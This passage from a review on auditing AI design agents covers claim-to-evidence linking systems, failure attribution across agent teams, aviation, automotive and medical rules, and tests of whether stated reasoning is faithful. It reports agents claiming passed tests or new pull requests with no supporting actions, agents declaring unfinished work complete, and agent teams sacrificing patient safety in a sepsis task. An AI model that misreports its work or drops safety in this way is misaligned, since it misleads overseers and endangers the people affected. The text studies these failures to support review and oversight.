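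If a firm uses one model to check another's design report against the log, the checking model could be too lenient in the same way. An engineer could find this out in a day or two by hand-checking about a hundred verdicts, as the researchers did.

### Claims about actions and claims about outcomes

An action claim says that the agent did something, such as "I ran the solver with a load of 2 kilonewtons", and the log can confirm it directly. An outcome claim says that something is now true, such as "the bracket meets its stress limit". The log can show only whether the agent ran a relevant check of that outcome and what the check returned. In the coding sessions, 63% of claims were about actions, 32% were about outcomes, and the rest were about things the agent had not done.

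Several unsupported claims described an outcome without the step that would have produced or confirmed it. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only file reads and text searches. Another announced a new pull request (a proposed change to the shared code) although it had only inspected existing work. An unsupported claim is not necessarily false, since the tests might have passed if someone had run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that review software should mark every outcome claim that has no verifying action in the log. For the bracket, the mark would appear next to "lasts 2,000 hours" until someone had run a 12-week oven test.

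The 9% figure probably won't apply to design work. Coding sessions are full of file searches that no reader wants listed, whereas a design run may consist of a few dozen solver calls that all matter. A formal design report also makes many more than four claims. The six action types would put a trial run and the final verification run in the same category, so a design study would need its own types. All the sessions came from one recording tool, and the researchers did not manage to repeat the study outside coding.

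The confusion between actions and outcomes is more likely to carry over to design. Design agents run in the same kind of loop, and in the EngiWorld tests the strongest models failed mainly by declaring unfinished work complete. Design checks also take more resources than software tests, which makes them easier for an agent to skip.

### Tying each claim to a tool result

Several systems from 2026 try to close this gap by linking each claim to evidence. They differ mainly in when the link is made and what makes it.

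In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) build the links from the log. Their program runs beside an unmodified agent. Ordinary software copies the messages, tool calls and results into a bottom layer of records, then a language model groups the records into units of work and adds links such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". For the bracket, a stress script would use a table of yield strengths and produce a results file, which would support the claim that the bar is strong enough.

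In one demonstration, an agent added a function to a software library and tested it, then noticed an unhandled case, patched the code and tested again. The final message mentioned one passing run, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour. A reviewer can trust the graph's bottom layer because it is a copy of the record. Kim and colleagues warn that the links above it can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong", so the program keeps the original records one click away. They present two demonstrations but report no test with reviewers.

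An agent can also link each sentence to its evidence as it writes. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that uses tools to answer questions about images. For each sentence, the model identifies the tool call and the piece of evidence, and labels the sentence's relation to that evidence as quotation, compression or inference. For the bracket, a quotation would repeat the database's yield strength of 600 megapascals, a compression would summarise a table of test results, and an inference would conclude that 97 megapascals is below the limit of 400. Inferences need the closest reading because their conclusions do not appear in the evidence.

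During training, the model earned a reward only if its answer was right and every link was valid:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) × (1 if every link is valid, otherwise 0) × (base + bonus × share of tool calls cited)

A link is valid if the tool call took place, the cited evidence is genuine and the evidence supports the sentence. The model trained with links answered 78.2% of 2,550 test questions correctly, compared with 70.9% for the same model trained on tool use without links. It also made fewer tool calls, 3,486 compared with 4,949. In design, the bonus could discourage an agent from running extra checks or testing alternatives, because uncited calls reduce its reward, unless its justification has to mention them.

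A model judge performs some of TRACER's link checks, and the 0.185 kappa is a reason for caution about those checks. Yu, Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that a valid link doesn't prove the model used the evidence to reach its answer.

A third approach stores each claim as a separate record. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI agents that do scientific research. In one of its examples, a draft gives a result as 87.4, but the results table lists 84.7. The claim's record points to the exact value in the table, and a checking program adds the verdict "fail" with its own name and version number. Later verdicts are added to the record and never overwrite earlier ones. A reviewer can retrieve every final claim that has no evidence or has failed a check.

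Yin and colleagues also distinguish "derived from" links from "supported by" links. A reporting agent may copy a load of 2 kilonewtons from another agent's message, so its sentence derives from that message, but the message is not evidence for the load. A system with only one kind of link would hide this difference. The proposal has not yet been tested with users, and they note that a trace can faithfully record a bad criterion.

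*LLM-ADAM* (Eslaminia, Cai and colleagues, 2026) screens 3D-printing instructions for likely defects before printing starts, and its records separate one agent's work from another's. One agent extracts settings such as the nozzle temperature, and another takes the recommended ranges from the manuals. Ordinary software calculates how far each setting lies outside its range, and a last agent predicts whether the part will be defective. An engineer who doubts the prediction can check the settings, the ranges and the differences in turn.

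The system classified 87.5% of 200 files correctly, compared with 59.5% for a single model. The single model did not receive the manuals, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from dividing the work. Eslaminia and colleagues did not test whether the intermediate tables help engineers find errors faster.

### Finding the agent at fault

When a run with several agents fails, someone has to find out which agent to fix, a task researchers call failure attribution. They usually look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Other agents may pass this error on without having caused it, and the wrong final answer is its result.

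The most common test of failure attribution, Who&When, has 184 failed runs on general question-answering and web tasks, none of them in engineering design. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked current commercial models to identify the agent and step at fault in some of these runs. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an older model, trace how information passed between steps and then consider which correction would have rescued the run. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 other failed runs and kept each agent's inputs as well as its outputs.

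| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, short runs, best model on each measure | 67% | 52% |
| The same, long runs | 82% | 39% |
| Liao and colleagues, short runs | 67% | 50% |
| The same, long runs | 74% | 33% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| The same, full records | 66% | 30% |
| The same, full records and the ability to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

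Current models can often name the agent at fault but usually miss the faulty step in a long run. Judging by their percentages, Zheng and colleagues seem to have used only 28 long runs, so a single run changes a score by almost four percentage points. Hand-overs between agents seem to cause much of the difficulty, since scores on single-agent runs are already so close to the maximum that *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves those runs out of a newer version of the test. Finding several simultaneous faults is harder still. On one such test in *AgentSoV* (2026), GPT-5.5 found the exact set of faults in 8% of cases when it went through the log step by step, and a specialised method found it in 47%.

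Chen and colleagues' results give design teams a practical reason to log each agent's inputs. Without this record, an engineer can see that the simulation agent used a load of 2 kilonewtons but not whether it chose that load or received it from another agent.

A model's written diagnosis may also leave out information that the model contains. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier picked the right step in 48% of short runs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. The comparison favours the classifiers because they learned from labelled examples that the prompted models were not given.

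People also disagree about blame. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) notes that agreement between human labellers is often low. In the study by Chen and colleagues, before the experts settled doubtful cases together, their labels had an agreement of 0.72 on which agent was to blame and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect.

The rules for assigning blame differ too. Suppose a requirements agent sets the beam's load too low, and the agent responsible for checking loads misses the error. Under Liao and colleagues' rule, the requirements agent is at fault because correcting its step would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent because the run was still recoverable until that agent missed the error. A firm needs to choose a rule before it compares scores or decides which agent to change.

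All of these methods start from a run already known to have failed. Liao and colleagues' method defines success using only the original request. If the client's request specifies a load of 2 kilonewtons, a beam that holds 2 kilonewtons counts as a success, and the method has no failure to trace until the machine starts to vibrate.

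## Auditability in aerospace and other high-stakes industries

An auditor usually examines a design before anyone knows whether it will fail, and often years after the engineers finished it. Trace links would let the auditor follow the bracket's design from the client's brief to the titanium bar and its stress calculation. To check the decision, the auditor also needs to know which edition of the materials database the agent used, whether anyone else checked the calculation, and who approved the result.

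Auditability is the ability of an independent person to reconstruct and check a decision from retained records. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, add that the auditor should be able to assign the decision to a responsible person or component. They treat this separately from interpretability, which concerns how well people can understand an agent's behaviour. An auditable design process needs four things besides trace links:

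- **Retained versions.** The firm keeps the requirement, input files, prompt, model version, scripts and tool versions that produced the result, even after newer ones replace them.
- **Independent review.** Someone who did not produce the analysis checks it.
- **Reproducible or attributable runs.** A repeated run gives the same result, or the records show what caused the difference.
- **A named person** who answers for the result.

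A run that uses a language model is hard to reproduce, because the same prompt can produce different text and the provider may withdraw the model long before an engine designed with it goes out of service. An auditor can still repeat the calculation from the saved input files if a solver performed it rather than the language model.

### DUCTILE at GKN Aerospace

*DUCTILE* (Pradas Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) describes a system built on this separation and tested at GKN Aerospace, whose engines division in Sweden makes jet engine parts. GKN employs the lead author and paid for part of the research. The company's existing scripts for routine analyses stopped working whenever a customer changed a file format. In DUCTILE, an agent reads the company's written procedure, inspects the input data and writes the code that connects one program to the next. The agent leaves the calculations to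 engineering tools that the company has already verified, and an engineer supervises.

The researchers drew twelve requirements from the literature and from guidance by certification bodies. Seven of them bear directly on auditability:

| Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Inspectability | Engineers and auditors can read the prompts, plans, tool calls and intermediate files |
| Reproducibility | The firm fixes and logs the model, prompt, tool versions and inputs, so it can repeat a run or find the cause of a difference |
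| Deterministic execution | Verified tools do the engineering calculations; the model only coordinates them and writes code |
| Traceability and auditability | Every file has a link to the step that produced it, with the inputs, messages, time and a checksum |
| Human oversight | Engineers review the plan and sign off the output |
| Repeated evaluation | The agent passes known test cases in several independent runs, with more runs for riskier tasks |
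| Change control | Any change to the model, prompt, tools or procedure triggers a new evaluation |

The other five cover data protection, tolerance of routine variation, monitoring, simple connections to tools and clear documentation. None of the twelve requires the agent to justify its decisions, although Pradas Gómez and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent reports its assumptions.

The test case was the turbine rear structure, a load-bearing part at the back of a jet engine. A neighbouring part had changed, so the engine manufacturer sent new loads. The shape of the structure and the analysis method stayed the same, but the new delivery differed from the previous one in four ways:

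| Change | Effect on an ordinary script |
|---|---|
| The file is in YAML format instead of JSON | The script cannot read it |
| The loads are in imperial units instead of metric | Silent error |
| Two points are called left and right instead of port and starboard | The finite-element run fails |
| All forces in the x direction need a correction factor of 1.04 | Silent error |

A silent error lets the analysis finish but produces a wrong answer. One pound of force is about 4.4 newtons, so a script that treated pounds as newtons would make the loads less than a quarter of their true size, which an experienced engineer might notice. Without the correction factor, the x forces would be only about 4% too low, which is much harder to spot. The task description stated the factor, so the agent did not have to work it out.

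Two engineers each prepared the loads with the agent. The first, who had used agents before, asked for a plan. The agent read the documents and presented seven steps that covered all four changes. The engineer approved the plan, let the agent finish, then inspected its script and output files. The second engineer, who was new to agents, asked for one step at a time and checked a single load case before moving on. Both engineers got the same correct files and said the agent's actions were easy to follow. The agent made no mistakes in either session, so the sessions do not show which way of supervising catches mistakes better.

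The researchers then had the agent work alone on a longer task that also included building and solving the finite-element model. It met a company expert's criteria in all ten runs. In a variant, the instructions told the agent to stop if the inputs did not match the procedure. It stopped every time and listed the four differences. Since one sentence in the instructions determines whether the agent adapts or stops, an auditor needs to see the instructions as well as the action log.

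A model judge agreed with the expert on every run. This is weak evidence that the judge is reliable, because every run was correct, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed just as often.

### What ten passes in a row show

DUCTILE measures reliability with pass^k, which counts a test case as passed only if the agent succeeds in all k independent runs. This is much stricter than pass@10, used for LLM-IDA, which requires only one success in ten runs. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten.

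Ten passes still leave a lot of uncertainty about the true pass rate, p. The chance of k passes in a row is p^k. If p were 0.5, ten passes would be very surprising, so the result is good evidence against such a low value. By the usual convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would give the observed result a chance below 5%. The lowest value they cannot reject is the lower bound at 95% confidence:

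p^k = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/k)

For ten passes, this gives 0.05^(1/10) = 0.74.

| Passes in a row, with no failures | Pass rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |

The agent's true pass rate may well be above 74%, since a perfect agent would also have passed ten out of ten. But ten runs can't distinguish a perfect agent from one that fails on a quarter of its runs. To support a pass rate of 99%, a firm would need 299 runs with no failures, or 473 with one.

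Pradas Gómez and colleagues recommend three runs per test case during development and at least ten before deployment, with more as the task becomes more critical or the agent more independent. They compare these numbers with the strength values that aerospace engineers use for metals. At least 99% of the material will exceed its A-basis strength, with 95% confidence. For B-basis strength, the proportion is 90%. Ten runs is well short of the 29 needed to reach the B-basis level.

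The bound also applies only to this scenario, with the same model, prompt, tools and documents. The researchers had improved the system during development, partly by switching to larger models when smaller ones made mistakes. The final ten runs fairly test the finished system on these four changes, but they don't measure how often it would handle a fifth change that nobody had thought of. Repeating the runs also wouldn't reveal a mistake in the acceptance criteria. If both the expert and the agent had forgotten the factor of 1.04, all the runs would have passed.

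A realistic evaluation would need hundreds of scenarios. With 200 scenarios and 299 runs of each, a firm would have to check 59,800 results, far too many for experts to read. Ordinary software could compare the numbers with known answers, but a model judge would probably have to assess the rest. Pradas Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown such judges to be valid for engineering.

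### Limits of the DUCTILE study

Pradas Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that two engineers are too few to represent the profession. They used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a task with a fixed sequence of steps. The agent worked only with text and data, so the study does not cover drawing parts or dividing them into finite elements. Rewording the prompt or the documents could also affect the agent's performance.

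The approach depends on good written procedures. While building the test case, the researchers found that only experienced engineers knew some of the steps, which had to be added to the company's documents. One document also contradicted another that it referred to about a setting for the computing cluster. The researchers fixed this during development but did not test how the final system would handle other contradictions, which they expect to make it less reliable.

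They also noticed that they were starting to rely too much on the agent. Once a second agent had approved a result, they were tempted to read the conclusion before examining the record. They suggest planting deliberate errors in the agent's answers, as airports insert images of fictitious weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert, though they have not tested this. A firm that did this would also learn what share of errors its engineers catch, but it would have to remove every planted error before using the results.

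### Aviation rules

In Europe, the firm that designs an aircraft part has to show that the part complies with the safety rules, whichever tools its engineers used. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires approved design organisations to have a design management system under a single accountable manager, and to have the evidence of compliance independently verified. EASA's guidance describes this verification as a check "by a person that did not create the compliance data", confirmed by that person's signature. The head of the design organisation or an authorised representative then signs a declaration of compliance.

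This guidance does not mention agents. If an engineer gives an agent the task, approves its plan and corrects its script, the engineer has arguably helped to create the data, so the safer reading is that a second person must verify the data. Verification by another agent would not meet the condition, because the guidance specifies a person.

AS9100, the aerospace industry's main quality standard, builds on the general standard ISO 9001. It requires firms to keep records of design inputs, reviews, verification, outputs and changes, including who authorised each change. A successor, IA9100, has been in preparation.

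These rules mostly require evidence that the design complies, and rarely the reasons for the design. For example, EASA guidance on approving certain design changes says the approval document should contain at least a description of the change and its classification, the applicable rules, references to the compliance documents, any effects on the product's limitations, and the name of the authorised signatory. The list does not include rejected alternatives, so an engineer could satisfy it for the titanium bracket without mentioning aluminium.

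A firm may also have to qualify a tool, which means producing evidence that it is dependable enough for its purpose. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Under the proposal, a firm that relies on the output for safety without that check should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, already works in much the same way, and its companion DO-330 describes how to qualify a tool.

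The paper sets out an approach and is not binding. EASA's more detailed texts on AI are also unfinished. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published for comment a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, which extends the guidance to more techniques and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

### Cars and medical devices

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, classifies software tools by whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related system or fail to detect one, and by how likely another step in the process is to prevent or catch that error. A tool needs no qualification if its faults can't affect safety or if the firm is highly confident of catching them. Otherwise, the firm needs further evidence, such as test results or the tool's record in earlier projects.

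Suppose an agent writes the tests for a brake controller and leaves out braking on ice. The missing test could let a dangerous fault through. Catching the omission depends on an independent engineer comparing the tests with the requirements. A second agent that runs on the same model would be a weaker safeguard, because it could overlook the same case.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI inside vehicles, such as a network that recognises pedestrians. A forthcoming standard, ISO 22440, deals more directly with AI tools. Its draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying them, according to June 2026 workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems.

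The main quality standard for medical devices is ISO 13485, which has been part of the US Food and Drug Administration's rules since 2 February 2026. It requires a design file for each type or family of device, methods for tracing design outputs to inputs, and review records that name the participants and the date. Firms must also validate the software they use in their quality system, with effort proportionate to the risk. The standard does require reasons for some specific choices. Design verification and validation plans that use statistical methods must explain the choice of sample size, and firms must record why they chose the product used for validation.

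The earlier US rules required every design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. ISO 13485 does not explicitly require this. A device maker that uses agents may want to keep the requirement, because the engineer who supervised the agent is a poor choice as the only reviewer.

### AI in a product and AI that designs it

New AI rules mostly cover AI that operates inside a product. A neural network that imitates a finite-element solver is a design tool while it runs on an engineer's computer. If the firm installs the same network in an engine controller to predict the bracket's temperature, the network becomes part of the product, and a wrong prediction could affect an engine in flight.

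| Industry | AI inside the product | AI used to design the product |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | EASA's proposed AI rules; ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard in preparation | Independent verification, signatures and, where necessary, tool qualification |
| Cars | ISO/PAS 8800 together with ISO 26262 | ISO 26262's rules on tools; the appendix in draft ISO 22440 |
| Medical devices | Medical device law and, for many devices, the EU AI Act | ISO 13485's design records and software validation |

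In June 2026, the plan was to publish ED-324/ARP6983 at the end of the year, according to ELISA.

Calls for explainable AI in aviation can also refer to either kind. Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. The objection is strongest for a system that acts during a flight, when the crew has no time to check it, whereas engineers can spend weeks testing a bracket that an agent designed.

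### The EU AI Act and design tools

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically (Article 12) and to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output (Article 13). Firms that supply or use such systems generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not normally apply to design tools, because such tools fit neither of the Act's two definitions of "high-risk". The first covers AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, if an outside body must assess the product. A design agent is not a component of the bracket it designs. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure. Engineering design is not on the list. An agent that also rated the engineers' performance could count as high-risk, because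 Annex III covers employment.

Under the original text of the Act, the high-risk duties apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The delay would not affect an ordinary design tool, since the duties do not cover it.

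Two of the Act's other provisions can affect design agents, but neither requires an agent to explain a design choice, such as why it chose titanium. Since August 2025, companies that release general-purpose models have had to provide documentation to firms that build on those models. Separate transparency rules require providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

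The Act applies to aircraft mainly through aviation law. In November 2025, EASA responded to the Act's requirements for high-risk AI by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in the areas of aviation that the Act identifies. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, in 2026, would build the specifications into the rules for each area.

The requirement to keep complete logs of design agents therefore has to come from the firm itself or from its industry's quality standards and certification rules. Six months of storage would also be far too short for a part that flies for thirty years.

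### Responsibility in agent teams

Certification rules assign responsibility to people, but several agents may have divided the work before a person signs off. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of agents can behave less ethically than a single agent. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why, mainly using two software tasks.

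In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The agents could not meet both goals, because catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The budget allows treatment for at most 14 patients, half the number with sepsis, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

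In some runs, a single agent built the whole program. In others, a project manager divided it among eight coding agents that could not message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with the other two models. In the second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from the model's strength or its results on another task.

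Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team these three behaviours accounted for. The sepsis results, across all five models, were:

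| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught over the ordinary team (percentage points) | Share of the gain explained by the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both a safety lead and a safety document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coding agent responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the project manager wrote before dividing the work. The document hardly affected testing, so Srinivasan and colleagues think it helped by making the agents more cautious. Combining the lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement in both software tasks. Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

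The 84% figure makes the explanation look more certain than it is. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to the number of cases each program had missed, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation. In the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. Catching more cases also raised costs by design, so the safety lead did not necessarily produce a better program overall. All the models came from Anthropic, and none of the tasks involved a physical product.

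The same problem could arise in engineering work such as the bracket design. A requirements agent sets the temperature, a materials agent chooses the alloy and a simulation agent calculates the stress. All three could do their jobs correctly without any of them checking whether the engine vibrates. A safety lead would have to examine the whole chain, including the assumptions between the steps.

An agent in this role could not also be the independent verifier that EASA's guidance describes, because it is not a person and its ability to change the files would make it an author of the compliance data. A firm could use a lead agent to find problems early and still have an engineer who made no changes check the result.

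A design team can also use fixed rules to make some decisions instead of leaving them to the agents. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a system in which agents can only propose changes. A central component checks each proposal against fixed rules, accepts or rejects it, and records the decision in a log from which nobody can delete entries. In Sterling's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either proposal fits the budget alone, but together they exceed it, so the component rejects one and records which rule it would have broken. The same method could enforce a weight limit that several design agents share.

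This audit trail does not rely on the agents' explanations. Sterling proves that the system enforces its rules whatever the agents propose, assuming the software matches the mathematical description. The proof does not rule out errors in the rules themselves, such as a weight limit entered as 200 grams instead of 150. Sterling developed the method for medical billing and the disclosure of security flaws, and many design decisions are harder to express as fixed rules.

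Legal responsibility is more complicated when agents come from different companies. Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that the liability rules now being developed assume a single agent, even though a main agent often delegates work to agents that other firms built. The aviation rules avoid part of this problem because the approved design organisation must account for its subcontractors' work and remains answerable for the design. The organisation would still need the other firms' logs to find out which agent caused an error.

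### Verified tools and sign-off without explanations

DUCTILE suggests that a firm may not need explanations from its agents if a verified tool does the calculation and a qualified engineer checks and signs the result. The rules largely support this view, since they focus on evidence of compliance. This approach also avoids relying on a model's account of itself.

As with the beam's load, the weak point is the verified tool's input. In DUCTILE, the agent interpreted the customer's data and wrote a script to prepare it for the company's loads tool. The company had verified the tool but could not verify the script in advance, because the agent wrote it during the run. The script and its output therefore needed checking every time.

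An engineer's signature on an analysis is only as reliable as the engineer's check. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 26% of runs, the highest rate consistent with the ten passes, and assume for illustration that the engineer catches 90% of mistakes. About 2.6% of analyses would still contain a mistake. If the engineer caught only half, 13% would. The DUCTILE experiment can't show which catch rate is closer to the truth, because neither engineer had a mistake to catch.

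Engineers rarely have time to check everything themselves, so a list of what the agent changed or assumed helps them choose where to look. For the first engineer at GKN, the plan served as this list and mentioned all four differences. The engineer could compare each difference with the customer's files, so the list was useful whether or not it described the agent's real reasoning.

Such a list can also mislead, because if the delivery had contained a fifth change that the agent missed, an engineer who checked only the listed items would have missed it too. A reviewer can reduce this risk by tracing one load case from the customer's raw file to the solver input without using the agent's notes. An x force of 1,000 pounds should appear in the input as about 4,626 newtons (1,000 × 4.448 × 1.04). A value of 4,448 would mean that the 1.04 correction factor is missing.

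## Faithfulness: whether the stated reasons drove the decision

The engineer at GKN could check every item in the agent's plan against the customer's files, so it didn't matter how the agent had arrived at the list. Many design reasons can't be checked this way. If an agent writes that it chose titanium over steel because saving 6 grams was worth the price, a reviewer can confirm the 6 grams, but not that the price affected the choice. The reviewer has to rely on the explanation being faithful, meaning that it gives the reasons that determined the decision.

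### Faithful, plausible and correct

Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader, and from correctness, which here means that the agent made the right choice. The engine bracket with its 300 °C limit shows how the three can come apart:

| What drove the choice | What the agent writes | Faithful | Plausible | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
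| Most parts in the project folder are titanium | Titanium, because it gives the lightest bar that passes at 300 °C | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aluminium's strength at room temperature | Aluminium, because its yield strength is 500 MPa | Yes | Yes, unless the reader asks at what temperature | No |
| The database returned data only for titanium | Titanium, because no other metal had data | Yes | No | Yes |
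| Aluminium came first in the list | Aluminium, because it is light and stiff | No | Yes | No |

The explanation about missing data helps the reviewer most, even though it reads worst, because it reveals that the agent never compared the metals. The explanation about the lightest bar can cause harm even though titanium is the right choice here. An agent that copies the project folder will also choose titanium for the next bracket, which may sit in cool air, where titanium may be the wrong choice.

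Researchers cannot yet read the cause of a choice directly from a language model's parameters, so they mostly look for it by experiment. A counterfactual test changes the thing a stated reason refers to. If the reason drove the decision, the decision should change in the way the reason implies. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the main forms of this test to two papers from 2023. Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted a model's reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. The models they tested are obsolete, but researchers still use both methods.

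### Three tests on the bracket

The simplest test changes an input:

1. Give the agent the original brief many times and record how often it chooses titanium.
2. Change one thing in the brief and run the agent the same number of times.
3. Calculate the effect of the change.
4. Compare the effect with what the justification implies.

effect = share of runs choosing titanium with the original brief − share with the changed brief

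Suppose the tester lowers the temperature limit from 300 to 40 °C. Aluminium keeps nearly all its strength at 40 °C, and a 15-gram aluminium bar would be as stiff as a 19-gram titanium one, so an agent that rejected aluminium because of the heat should now choose it. If the agent still picks titanium and praises its performance in demanding environments, the heat probably didn't drive its original decision.

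The customer's name does not affect the stress in the bar, so changing it from a tractor maker to a rocket company should not change the agent's choice of material. If the agent chooses titanium more often for the rocket company but never mentions the customer in its justifications, those justifications leave out a cause of the choice.

This test can miss a cause when another cause would lead to the same decision on its own. If the heat and the titanium parts in the project folder would each be enough to make the agent choose titanium, removing either one leaves the choice unchanged, and both look irrelevant. So the tester also has to remove both together.

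Another test keeps the same brief but edits what the agent wrote before deciding. The tester stops the agent after it has filled in its table of properties, changes the density of steel from 7.8 to 5.0 grams per cubic centimetre, and lets it continue. The steel bar would then weigh 17 grams and the titanium bar 20, so an agent that chooses the lightest bar should switch to steel. If it keeps titanium without comment, something other than the table determined the choice. The agent might also object that no steel is that light, which is sensible but reveals little about the role of the table. Labelling the metals A, B and C avoids this problem.

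The remaining test measures how much an explanation helps someone predict the agent's next choice. The tester tells engineers that the agent chose titanium at 300 °C and asks what the agent would choose at 40 °C, for a bracket twice as long, or on a smaller budget. Half of the engineers also see the agent's explanation.

gain = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it

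The subtraction is necessary because engineers can guess many of the answers from their own knowledge. The longer of the two titanium justifications should produce a gain because it gives the temperature, about 150 °C, below which aluminium would be the better choice. The empty one, about "demanding engine environments", probably would not.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a second language model as the predictor. Each prediction scores

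1 if g(x, r, y, x′) = y′, otherwise 0

where x is the original question, r the reasoning, y the answer, x′ the changed question, y′ the answer that the first model really gives to it, and g the predictor. For comparison, the same predictor also works without r.

### Separating an effect from chance

An agent can give different answers to the same brief. If it picks titanium in 90% of runs, two runs with the same brief will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. A tester who compares one run before a change to the brief with one run after it will therefore mistake random variation for an effect in nearly one in five cases where the change does nothing.

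With repeated runs, the tester can compare the effect with its standard error, which measures how much the effect would vary by chance:

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of runs choosing titanium before and after the change, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. An effect more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The counts in this example are invented:

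| Change | Titanium before | Titanium after | Effect (points) | Standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature limit, 300 to 40 °C | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 70 | 11 | 6.3 |
| Density of steel in the table, 7.8 to 5.0 | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 35 | 13 | 2.7 |
| Customer's name | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 15 | 12 | 1.3 |

The temperature clearly affects this agent's choice. The table also affects the choice but doesn't determine it, since the agent kept titanium in 11 of the 20 runs where the table favoured steel. The result for the customer's name is inconclusive. If the shares stayed the same over 200 runs of each version, the standard error would fall to 3.7 points, and the difference would be clear evidence that the name has an effect.

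A tester who tries twenty irrelevant changes should expect about one to pass the threshold by luck, so they should repeat any surprising result with fresh runs. The evaluation code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) includes a filter that makes such estimates less sensitive to test cases dominated by noise.

### Decisions that ignore an edited table

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran the editing test on twelve open models. They used four tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the answer, so each edit implies exactly one new answer. In the chemistry task, the model marked a student's work against six to eight true-or-false criteria, each worth some points, then gave a grade. The researchers flipped some of the marks and asked for the grade again. In the other tasks, the model judged a claim from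 the answers to yes-or-no questions, checked a statement against a table by writing a database query, and predicted a program's output from a step-by-step record of its variables.

They calculated two scores:

consistent before the edit = share of cases where C(m) = y

consistent before and after = share of cases where C(m) = y and C(m*) = y*

Here m is the structure the model wrote, m* is the edited version, y and y* are the model's answers, and C is the fixed rule. The averages below are taken over the scores of the twelve models, the largest of which was Qwen3-235B.

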